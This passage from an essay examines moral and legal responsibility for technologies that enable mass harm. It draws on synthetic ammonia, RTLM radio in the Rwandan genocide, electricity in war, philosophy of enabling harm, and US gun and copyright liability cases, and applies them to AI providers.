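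Germany in the First World War is a much better case for attributing deaths to ammonia. A blockade cut the country off from Chilean saltpetre, the natural source of nitrates, and earlier methods of extracting nitrogen from the air were inefficient and used a lot of energy. Haber's process gave Germany its own supply. Erisman and colleagues think this may have prevented a swift Allied victory. We can make a fairly definite comparison between Germany with synthetic ammonia and Germany without it, although nobody knows how many months the ammonia added to the war.

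Ammonia can be used to make fertiliser or explosives, so it makes killing possible without determining that anyone will be killed. Its link to food is also more stable than its link to war, because fertiliser raises yields whether or not a country is at peace, while ammonia contributes to mass killing only if somebody is trying to kill. Erisman and colleagues write that it remains questionable how beneficial the consequences were on balance. Comparing their two main figures can't settle this, because only the number of people fed is an estimate of the difference ammonia made.

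### Radio in Rwanda

Researchers have better evidence about the Rwandan genocide. In 1994 extremists from the country's Hutu majority seized control of the government and set out to kill the Tutsi minority. Between 500,000 and a million people died, many of them killed by their neighbours. RTLM, a radio station that members of the extremist movement had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsis and made clear that the government would not punish the killers. Writers and prosecutors later nicknamed the station "radio machete".

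Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate RTLM's effect. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, so one village may have had good reception and another nearby none, for reasons unrelated to politics. He used maps and engineering software to predict the signal in squares 90 metres wide, and calculated the share of each of 1,065 villages that the station reached. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, while allowing for altitude, uneven terrain and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 432,000 for violence as individuals.

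Full RTLM coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. By the formula 1 − 1/r, the station accounts for roughly 40 percent of prosecutions in a village with full reception. Its share in the country as a whole was much smaller because coverage was patchy. Militia violence also rose in villages within ten kilometres of those with reception, perhaps because militia members went there to recruit. Counting both effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10 percent of the total. Among the militias, the figure was 22,000 out of 77,000, or 29 percent, mostly through the effect on neighbouring villages.

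These are shares of the people who took part, not of the deaths. Militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing, so the share of deaths attributable to the station may have been well above 10 percent. Court records of perpetrators can't establish that.

Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant effect from the state station Radio Rwanda, whose propaganda was much less extreme. It should have had a similar effect if any radio signal made a village more violent, perhaps because better-connected villages differed in some other way. The cause was therefore RTLM's broadcasts rather than radio in general. To check the court records, he also used a household survey and found that mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost more of their children, especially sons.

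The political scientist Scott Straus had doubted the station's influence several years earlier. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, he reasoned that if RTLM had set off the genocide, the killing should have started first where people could hear it. He compared when violence began in about two thirds of the communes with four possible ranges for the station's signal, and none clearly supported the theory. A United Nations tribunal had listed about ten cases in which RTLM named people or places and attacks followed. Straus pointed out that even twenty times as many would be a small part of the violence. He concluded that the station's effect was "marginal but real".

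Straus relied on testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the west, was weaker than the 100-watt transmitter in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott, who got his specifications from the government's broadcasting agency, reports that the Mount Muhe transmitter had 1,000 watts of power. If that is correct, more people could hear RTLM than Straus thought, and his comparison of the station's reach with the dates of the violence is less informative.

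Even so, the two findings can be reconciled. Straus asked whether radio started the genocide and recruited most of the killers, while Yanagizawa-Drott asked how many more people took part because of it. If RTLM accounts for 10 percent of the perpetrators, the other 90 percent would have taken part without it, which is compatible with "marginal but real". Straus's 2019 version of *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, published after the new estimate, still describes the effects as marginal and dependent on circumstances. But 51,000 additional killers is a large effect in human terms, even if it is marginal to an explanation of the genocide.

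Some critics think the estimate is too high. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* questions whether the broadcasts caused listeners to take part at all, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. One weakness of the estimate is that Yanagizawa-Drott knew where people could receive RTLM but not who listened. In the average commune he studied, only about a third of households owned a radio. This makes it harder to say how the broadcasts worked, but it doesn't explain why villages with reception had more perpetrators than similar villages without it.

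The estimate could also be too low, because comparing villages misses any effect that was the same in all of them. Straus thinks RTLM helped hardliners coordinate and consolidate power nationally. If it did, it would have led to killings even in villages that never received the signal.

RTLM's influence depended on local conditions and on the threat of violence. Yanagizawa-Drott found signs that it was strongest where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a small minority. The station also had the backing of a government whose militias killed Hutus who opposed them, and listeners would probably have responded differently without that threat. Yet presenters could direct attackers to specific people by reading out their names.

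In Rwanda, RTLM's staff broadcast instructions using radio transmitters, which engineers had developed long before. With AI, a single system can be both the general technology and the source of the words. An AI developer therefore resembles a transmitter manufacturer in some cases and a broadcaster in others, even if the developer would never have chosen to broadcast what a particular user asked for.

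### Electricity in war

One can imagine Rwanda without RTLM, or even Germany without synthetic ammonia, while keeping most other things the same. Electricity is harder to remove because it changed armed forces in so many places at once. Ding and Dafoe call this a "general-purpose military transformation". They argue that technologies like electricity affect warfare only after a long delay and through a wide range of uses, partly by making civilian industry more productive.

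French troops used searchlights against the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a single electric trigger. In American factories, electric motors rose from less than 5 percent of installed power in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919, which made mass production possible. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Radar, one of the most important military uses of electricity, matured only in the 1940s, more than fifty years after the radio-wave experiments it depended on.

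Some of the delay came from institutional resistance rather than engineering problems. The United States Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea, where a captain out of contact with land could do as he liked.

Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. Submarines had few civilian uses and did little for industry. But the contrast rests on one pair of technologies, and the two were not entirely separate. Early submarines ran on electric batteries under water, so electricity contributed to their quick success.

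People at the time expected electricity to affect war much more directly. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry heard rumours of a German "death ray" and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into it. He thought such a weapon unlikely and was more interested in using radio to detect aircraft, which became radar. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

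These mistakes are a reason not to judge AI mainly by whether somebody will build the AI equivalent of a bomb. Ding and Dafoe complain that discussions of military AI concentrate on particular applications, such as autonomous weapons, and rarely consider AI's effects through industry. But they wrote in 2021, before AI agents could carry out long tasks.

Their history also shows a limit of the counterfactual share. No one can say what proportion of deaths in the Second World War was due to electricity. A world without it would have had different factories, cities and armies, and perhaps no such war. H_without has no definite value in this case, because there are many possible versions of that world and no good reason to choose one. The more thoroughly a technology has spread through society, the less meaningful a counterfactual share becomes. AI hasn't reached that point, and researchers can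 still compare people who have a particular model with people who don't.

### A difference of degree

Weapons and enabling technologies can lead to mass death by vastly different causal routes, but stability, specificity and generality are all matters of degree. Ding and Dafoe place technologies on a spectrum and admit that the boundary of the general-purpose category is somewhat fuzzy. They leave aircraft out of the category, though some other scholars include them.

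More human decisions usually come between a power station and a death than between a bomb and a death, but this is a difference of degree, not a sharp boundary. Somebody has to decide to turn electricity into a weapon, and somebody also has to decide to take a bomb out of its bunker and use it. Similarly, RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda could lead to killings only if listeners were willing to act on what they heard.

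Killers in the Rwandan genocide mostly used machetes and clubs. Machetes are farm tools, and few of the people who made them can have intended them for murder. But when a killer swings a machete, its connection with the victim's death is as stable and direct as a sword's. The fact that swords are designed for killing doesn't change how the victim dies, though it may matter a great deal to how we judge the people who make them.

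## Who is morally responsible when someone else does the harm

A manufacturer whose machetes were used to kill people in Rwanda might say that a machete is neither good nor bad, and that only the killers did wrong. Noam Chomsky reportedly took the same view of technology in general, comparing it to a hammer, which "doesn't care" whether its owner builds a house or crushes someone's skull (quoted in Heyndels 2023, *Technology and Neutrality*). If this is right, moral questions about a technology are for its users to answer, and gun makers are in the same moral position as electricity producers.

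### Whether technology is neutral

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of neutrality in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows:

1. A technological object contains values only if someone could find them in it by observation.
2. Nobody can find values in an object by observation.
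3. Technological objects therefore contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that every human decision involves values.

Pitt's main example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. According to a famous story, which some historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who depended on them to reach the beach. Pitt challenges his readers to find the racism in the blueprints, arguing that the height of a bridge is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and that the bridge is only stone and brick.

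Boaz Miller rejects both premises. He thinks values can be most effective when people don't notice them, as with the bars on city benches that stop homeless people from lying down. Under his test, an object embodies a value if its function is good or bad in itself, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The furnaces in the Nazi death camps pass this test. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people because no mourners would come to collect them.

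Heyndels agrees with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. An expert may still see a value that most people overlook, so the benches don't refute Pitt's first premise. Heyndels thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat a bridge as only a lump of matter. People also made the bridge to do a job, which it can do well or badly, and no description of its weight and shape would reveal that. He argues that people make technological objects to perform functions, that researchers can discover those functions (historians do so from archives), and that the functions often reveal values.

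The last step is the most doubtful. Pitt could reply that a historian who reads Moses's letters finds racism in Moses, not in the bridge. Boaz Miller's best answer is that objects last. If the story is true, the bridges kept buses away from the beach long after Moses died and public attitudes changed, which gives us some reason to locate the value in the bridges themselves.

Heyndels notes that Pitt defends the very strong claim that no object could ever embody a moral value. One death-camp furnace is enough to refute it, even if hammers and power stations may still be neutral. Unlike Pitt's view, Boaz Miller's test can therefore separate weapons from general-purpose technologies. A hand grenade's casing breaks into fragments, and the only reasonable purpose of this is to wound people. The copper windings in a generator serve thousands of purposes. A large AI model mostly resembles the generator,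 because the training that enables it to write a love letter also enables it to write a threat. But if a developer gave a model extra training that was useful only for attacking hospitals, that model would be more like the grenade.

The debate over whether technology is neutral can't settle who is to blame. Pitt worries that people will excuse themselves by calling machines evil. Boaz Miller replies that arms dealers already use neutrality as an excuse, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, admitted exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. Both are right about the excuses. Petrol is about as neutral as a product can be, but it is still wrong to sell a can of it to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house.

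### Making things whose purpose is to harm

John Forge thinks weapons are exceptional because they are the only objects people design to do something everyone agrees is bad. Harming people requires a justification, and so does giving others the means to harm them. Designing a weapon is therefore wrong unless the designer can justify it, and Forge thinks the only plausible justification is that the weapon will prevent harm.

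He doubts that this justification ever succeeds, because whether a weapon is used for defence or attack depends on who has it and when, which its designer can't control. One German tank division, for example, took part in the invasions of Poland, France and the Soviet Union, then spent the last years of the war trying to hold back the Soviet army.

In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Forge extends his account to research that isn't meant to produce weapons. He thinks morality requires us not to harm people but only encourages us to help them, since we can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone. He concludes that scientists should avoid research with harmful outcomes before they look for research that prevents harm. He holds them responsible for what they intend, what they foresee and what they should have foreseen. What someone should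 have foreseen depends on their role. If a railway guard forgets to check a carriage door and someone falls out, we blame the guard but not a passenger who also failed to check.

Forge's argument requires weapons makers to justify their work, but it doesn't show that they never can. Most people think it right to supply pistols to the police, even though some officers will misuse them. Michael Faraday had even less idea what people would do with electricity than weapons makers have about the uses of their products, so unpredictability doesn't set weapons apart. Weapons differ because people using a pistol are nearly always injuring or threatening someone, or preparing to do so, whereas most uses of electricity harm nobody. A weapons maker therefore has to explain why its product should exist at all. The maker of an enabling technology usually doesn't have to, but on Forge's account it is still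 responsible for harms it should have foreseen.

### Giving others the means to do great harm

Seumas Miller, another philosopher in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, proposes a "no means to harm" principle. People should not foreseeably give others the means to intentionally do great harm, even if the givers don't want that harm to happen. The principle applies if the means could do great harm and the recipients would use them to do it, given the chance. Miller allows exceptions, such as arming the police.

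Miller's main example is research on mousepox. Scientists wanted to make mice sterile to control mouse plagues in Australia, but the work produced a highly virulent strain of the virus. Terrorists might use the same method to make a strain of smallpox that existing vaccines could not stop. In a later case, researchers in the United States and the Netherlands created a form of bird flu that spread easily between ferrets, a good model for humans. The research was supposed to help with vaccines. Miller points out that this justification fails if, as critics said, the research was unlikely to help. Whether the research was permissible therefore depends partly on a scientific question about its benefits.

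Guns are not dual use in Miller's sense, because harm is their primary use. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018), he wants a definition that excludes machetes, and is mainly concerned with harm on a very large scale. In the earlier chapter he also required the means of harm to be new, which rules out baseball bats, because people have used solid objects as clubs since prehistory. By these standards, the dual-use problems in AI include a model's ability to help design a virus but not its ability to write a cruel letter.

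The principle is harder to apply to a company with millions of customers. A power company can be sure that some of its customers will do terrible things. If that were enough to violate the principle, nobody could sell electricity without violating it. But if suppliers violated it only when they knew which customer was dangerous, a scientist could publish instructions for making a plague without violating it, because the scientist wouldn't know which readers were dangerous.

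In an invented example, a dealer has one customer and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the customer will use the purchase to commit a murder. A company has ten million customers, each with a one-in-ten-million chance of doing the same. The expected number of murders is one for the company and only half of one for the dealer, yet the dealer's sale seems far worse. One reason is that the dealer can prevent the murder by turning away one person, while the company would have to turn away ten million. Knowledge of a particular customer therefore matters partly because it lets the seller prevent harm without turning away many harmless customers. The scientist who publishes the instructions has no such knowledge but can also prevent the harm easily by leaving them out, and honest readers would lose very little.

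### Doing, allowing and enabling

Philosophers have traditionally distinguished doing harm from allowing it. If John pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Tom, John does harm. If the cart is already rolling and John could stop it with a rock but doesn't, he allows harm. But suppose a rock is already in the cart's path and John takes it away. Philosophers disagree about whether this is doing or allowing harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland argue in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that it is neither, and call it enabling harm.

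Their account depends on whether the person contributed by acting rather than by failing to act, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from his action to the injury. A person does harm if both are true, allows harm if neither is, and enables harm if he acts but no unbroken process connects his action to the injury. John enables harm when he removes the rock, because the process that injures Tom is the cart's rolling, which John didn't start.

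Barry and Øverland think people must make greater sacrifices to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater sacrifices to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it, as Woollard (2019) explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. Suppliers count as enablers. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, and he considers knowingly providing the means of harm a particularly bad form of enabling.

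Some philosophers, including Rickless, treat enabling harm as a kind of allowing harm. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling is harder to justify than allowing, partly because people may reasonably rely on an obstacle to harm staying in place. This could matter for AI safeguards, because it seems worse for a developer to secretly switch off a filter that others rely on than to fail to add a new one.

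Barry and colleagues also ran experiments on how other people judge such cases. Asked who should compensate the victim, participants treated a blameworthy enabler much like someone who had done the harm, and an innocent enabler more like someone who had merely allowed it. The experiments can't establish that these judgements are correct, but they suggest that for a supplier, being an enabler may matter less than what it knew and intended.

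Woollard agrees that an unbroken sequence is important but thinks Barry and Øverland describe it too narrowly. In simple cases they explain it as a transfer or release of energy, which doesn't fit many human sequences, such as a donation through internet banking. Barry and Øverland don't claim that it does, and the case of suppliers shows why it can't. If a murderer electrocutes someone, energy flows without a break from the power station into the victim's body, while an AI model that explained how to do it would have contributed only words. Yet hardly anyone would think that the power company did the killing, or that it is more to blame than the AI provider. Tracing the energy leaves out the murderer's decision, which most people would consider the most important factor.

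### A free choice in between

Many people think that a killer's free choice relieves everyone who helped earlier of responsibility, and English and American criminal law includes a rule of this kind. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that the rule is wrong as a moral principle. He compares two versions of a case with characters from the television series *The Wire*, in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, knowing that the shot has an 80 percent chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed, and Omar kills him.

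Stringer has the same control over his own action, the same aim and the same expectation of success in both versions. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both. Omar is fully to blame as well. Finding a second culprit doesn't reduce the first one's blame, because the two men don't have to share a fixed amount of it.

Stringer intends the killing, but most suppliers just want to make a sale and would prefer that nobody got hurt. Blomberg thinks people can also be responsible for another person's crime through recklessness or negligence, but are then less than fully to blame. On his view, a careless supplier is less guilty than Stringer because it didn't intend the killing, but the killer's freedom doesn't excuse the supplier.

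A contributor's responsibility need not shrink with each free choice that other people make between the contribution and the harm, though some think it does. Suppose a dealer hands a rifle to a man he knows is planning a massacre. If he instead sends it through two couriers who also know the plan, the couriers are guilty too, but the dealer is no less guilty. When distance does seem to reduce responsibility, the usual explanation is that people further from the harm know less about it, as with most of the workers who generated power for Oak Ridge.

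The killer's freedom still matters, but less. Trade would be impossible if sellers had to treat every customer as a potential murderer, and treating customers that way would insult them. A supplier may therefore presume that people will use its product decently until there is evidence that they won't. This presumption is weaker for more dangerous products, so a seller of explosives should ask more questions than a seller of bread.

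### "Someone else would have sold it"

Governments that sell weapons to brutal regimes often say that the victims would have been no better off without the sale, because the regime would have bought the weapons elsewhere. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and replies that the sales often do make victims worse off. This might happen even when there are other sellers, if their weapons cost more, work less well or arrive later.

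The argument that a seller isn't responsible because the harm would have happened anyway is weak even when its facts are right. Barry imagines ten people pushing a boulder off a hill onto the people below, when five would have been enough. No one person's effort made a difference, but each of the ten contributed to the deaths. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* adds that victims may reasonably take a sale as an insult, because it implies that their interests don't matter.

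Carnegie Council's *Dealing with Enablers in Mass Atrocities* uses a stricter definition than Barry's. A third party counts as an enabler only if the atrocities would not have reached the same extent without its support, and if it knew or should have known how that support was likely to contribute. A supplier with many rivals eager to take its place might not meet this definition, though it would still meet Barry's.

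Barry's approach seems better for assigning blame, but substitutes matter when a supplier is deciding what to withhold from everyone. If any library has the same information, removing it from a product inconveniences honest users without protecting anyone. The supplier still isn't entitled to give it to someone who has said he wants to kill people. Refusing him has almost no downside and might at least delay him.

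### Four suppliers and one killer

Suppose Paul loses his job at a warehouse and later kills three former colleagues there with a pistol and a home-made bomb. He built the bomb from fertiliser in a workshop with mains electricity, and planned the attack with the help of an AI model that runs on its provider's computers. None of the suppliers wanted anyone to die. The table shows how they differed before the attack.

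| Supplier | Main purpose of the product | What the supplier normally knows about Paul | What an honest customer loses if the supplier refuses | How easily Paul could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | Almost anything | How much electricity he uses | Light, heating and refrigeration | Easily, with a small generator |
| Fertiliser seller | Growing crops | What he buys, and what he tells the shop | One purchase, perhaps only delayed | With difficulty, if other sellers are careful |
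| Gun maker | Injuring or threatening, and sport | Usually nothing, because a dealer serves him | A means of self-defence or a hobby | Easily, if other makers' guns are on sale |
| AI provider | Almost anything done with words or code | Everything he types into the model | One answer, or the whole account | Depends on what he asks for |

If nobody had any warning, the power company and the fertiliser seller are innocent enablers. The gun maker didn't know about Paul either, but it can't say that he misused the pistol in an unexpected way, because he used it for what pistols are designed to do. It needs the kind of justification that Forge demands, such as the value of guns to the police and to people defending themselves, and it would have needed one even if Paul had never bought the pistol.

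Suppose now that each supplier learns something. A worker from the power company comes to read the meter, sees the half-built bomb and says nothing. This is a serious wrong, but it has little to do with selling electricity, since a plumber who kept quiet would be guilty of much the same thing. The fertiliser seller notices that Paul wants a tonne of ammonium nitrate but has no land and won't say what it is for. Here the suspicious fact is about the sale itself. Forge points out that people can physically contain ammonium nitrate, unlike the knowledge of how to make it, so the seller can act on its suspicion by withholding the fertiliser. If it sells anyway, it becomes a blameworthy enabler.

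If Paul used the model only to draft a letter to his landlord, the AI provider is in the same position as the power company. The more his requests reveal, the more the provider resembles the fertiliser seller. If he asks how to hurt as many people as possible at a warehouse, the provider is like a seller whose customer explains his plans while paying. The model also tailors its advice to him, and a human shop assistant who did that would share the blame. Heyndels thinks that only people can properly be blamed, at least for now, so in this case the blame falls on Paul and on the people who built and ran the system.

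However, a provider can store every request without knowing what its customers are planning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a murder, and that an automatic filter flags 90 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The filter flags 90 people who are planning a murder and about 100,000 innocent people, including novelists and worried relatives. Fewer than one flagged user in a thousand is planning a murder. Reporting all of them to the police would be outrageous, but declining to answer a question does an innocent user little harm. So a provider should refuse to help on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the police. It should also have people look more closely at the worst cases, because a refusal won't stop Paul from trying elsewhere.

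Never looking at requests would be a poor way for a provider to avoid this trouble, as Forge's railway guard shows. An AI provider offers advice on almost anything to almost anyone, and it is often the only party besides the user that can see what the advice is for. This gives it a reason to accept the job of looking, with proper limits to protect privacy, whereas nobody expects a power company to work out from a meter what its customers are building. If the provider has told the public that it screens for dangerous requests, it has already accepted the job, and its failure to look is like the guard's.

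The provider's purpose also matters. A company that trained a model specifically to plan attacks, and advertised it to people with grudges, would be harder to defend than the gun maker, which at least has legitimate customers. Selling such a model to an army would raise the same questions as selling an army any other weapon.

A developer that publishes the model's weights sees no more of Paul than the gun maker does, and it can't refuse him anything once he has a copy. But it published them knowing that strangers with bad intentions would also download the model, so not knowing about Paul in particular is a weak defence. Its position is similar to that of the scientist deciding whether to publish instructions for a plague. Its chance to prevent the harm comes before release, when it can test what someone like Paul could do with the model and consider how much honest users would lose without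 that ability.

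## How the law divides liability between makers and users

If the families of Paul's victims sued his four suppliers in an American court, only the gun maker could rely on a federal statute written to protect its industry from such suits. The power company would almost certainly win too, under ordinary rules that apply to anyone who sells something useful. American liability law doesn't reflect John Forge's view that weapons makers have more to justify than other manufacturers, and the statute gives gun makers an important advantage.

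### What a victim normally has to prove

Most suits against a supplier are for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the supplier had a duty to take care, and that its failure to do so caused the injury. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the supplier's carelessness, and that the two are connected closely enough to make it fair for the supplier to pay. The second requirement, called proximate cause, depends mostly on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. A careless driver who knocks down a power line may have to pay for the fire it starts, but not for every later loss that can be traced to the power cut.

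A crime committed by someone else can break the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Judges used to assume that it nearly always did, but modern courts are more likely to ask whether the risk of such a crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel clerk who hands out room keys without checking names can't put all the blame on the thief who asks for one. In this respect, civil law is closer to Blomberg's view than the criminal-law rule he attacks is.

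For a few activities, reasonable care is no defence. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage to neighbours' houses even if it did everything right. Lawyers call this strict liability, and it applies to activities that are abnormally dangerous. The usual American test comes from the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The second condition exempts general-purpose technologies from strict liability almost by definition. Cars kill far more people than blasting does, but driving is so common that an injured person generally has to prove that the driver was careless.

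Shooting victims tried to use this rule against gun makers in the 1980s. Courts rejected their claims, mainly because selling a pistol does not injure anyone unless someone later misuses it.

### The gun makers' shield

American cities then tried other theories. In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance that imposed costs on the city's police, fire department and public hospital. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) reports that these suits spread until the plaintiffs represented 30 states. Congress responded by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which bars most suits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over crimes that other people commit with their products.

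Supporters of the bill feared that a single successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million injury suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. That doesn't fully answer the fear, since one verdict would be enough if it were large. Senator Dianne Feinstein made a better objection, that the bill gave gun companies "an immunity no other industry in America has today". Under ordinary law, a careless company can be liable even if somebody else is liable too.

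The Act's stated aim is to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals when the gun "functioned as designed and intended". This covers nearly every shooting, because a gun that kills somebody is normally doing what its designers intended. It is an odd defence for a manufacturer, since a product can function as intended and still be designed for harm. Boaz Miller's example of an object whose design embodies a harmful purpose is the grenade, which also functions as intended.

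The Act has six exceptions. Two have little to do with shootings by strangers: a buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty, and the Attorney General can enforce the gun laws. Victims can sue someone convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the recipient would use it for a violent or drug crime. They can also sue a seller who broke certain safety laws, or who supplied a gun to someone the seller knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. Everytown Law's *VI. Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a gun-control group's guide for lawyers, explains that this last claim must also be valid under state law. This exception would cover a dealer who sold Paul a pistol after hearing him threaten his former colleagues.

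Another exception allows suits over defective guns, but if somebody committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun, that act "shall be considered the sole proximate cause" of the injury. Suppose a thief steals a pistol and murders someone with it, and a cheap lock would have prevented anyone but the owner from firing it. A court would normally ask whether the theft and murder were foreseeable enough for the maker to share responsibility, but Congress decided that the maker is never liable in such cases.

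Most litigation has concerned the remaining exception, which lawyers call the predicate exception. It allows a suit if the company knowingly broke a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns and thereby caused the harm. Federal appeals courts in New York and California ruled that general public-nuisance laws don't qualify. But Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of the children and staff murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 sue under a state law against unfair trade practices. The families argued that advertisements had promoted the killer's rifle for "waging war and killing human beings". The case settled for $73 million in 2022, and California and New Jersey then passed consumer-protection laws aimed at the gun industry.

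Some members of Congress want to narrow these openings. A U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would require courts to immediately dismiss pending suits of the barred kind, including any claims made in them. Other members have introduced bills to repeal the shield in every Congress since 2013.

### Mexico's case against Smith & Wesson

Mexico has hardly any legal gun shops, but smugglers bring in large numbers of guns from the United States. In 2021 its government sued seven American manufacturers and said that up to 90 percent of the guns found at Mexican crime scenes came from across the border. It mainly complained that the companies had not taken reasonable care to prevent trafficking. The Act barred that claim, so Mexico argued under the predicate exception that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

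The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan (2025) wrote that aiding and abetting requires a person to do something to help a crime along and to want it to succeed. An ordinary merchant does not become liable merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

Kagan illustrated the rule with a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who distributed it illegally. The average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. This doctor was getting 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy had joined in the crime because it sold him these quantities, gave him special discounts on his largest orders, and kept selling after the federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned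 it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

Mexico's allegations were much weaker. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico did not name the dealers it accused or explain how the manufacturers would know which ones were crooked. Mexico itself said the manufacturers treated crooked and honest dealers alike. It also complained that they did not restrict bulk sales or supervise dealers, but failing to stop a crime rarely counts as helping with it. The companies' military-style rifles and a pistol decorated with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata did not help Mexico's case either, because many law-abiding people buy the same guns.

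The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out that the Act prevents plaintiffs from winning on negligence alone, so the Court never considered whether the manufacturers had been negligent. The Court also left proximate cause undecided. The manufacturers had counted eight steps between their conduct and a crime in Mexico. The appeals court that sided with Mexico had replied that a later crime can't always break the chain of causation, or the predicate exception would never apply. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* is right that a plaintiff with evidence like that in the morphine case could still sue.

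### Products and services with many uses

The rules for general-purpose products come partly from copyright law. In the 1970s Sony sold the Betamax, an early home video recorder, and film studios sued because customers were copying television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller responsible for illegal copies. The product need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale.

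A distributor can be liable even if its product passes that test. Grokster gave away file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to copy music and films. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), Justice David Souter wrote that a company that distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement by its users. Grokster had sent users a newsletter advertising the popular copyrighted works they could get. Many people would similarly blame a firm that advertised an ordinary product to people with grudges.

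On 25 March 2026 the Court went further in the defendant's favour. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for keeping customers who shared music illegally. According to Justia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Court reversed the finding of liability on which that award depended. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but would have left open the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting, as Ronald Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*.

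Eric Goldman (2026), in *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*, welcomes the outcome but expects the new test to cause confusion, because "tailored to infringement" has never been the governing standard before. The Court defined that phrase by asking whether a service has substantial lawful uses, which is the Betamax test. In a patent case that June, the Court added that encouragement to infringe can be implicit but must be clear and affirmative, so a company isn't liable merely because somebody could read its marketing as hinting at infringement.

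Before its copyright ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way about a massacre in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting ISIS recruit and raise money on their sites. The Court ruled unanimously against the family, reasoning that creating such a platform is no more blameworthy than creating email, mobile phones or the internet. The companies knew that ISIS used their services, but they had given it no special treatment, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack.

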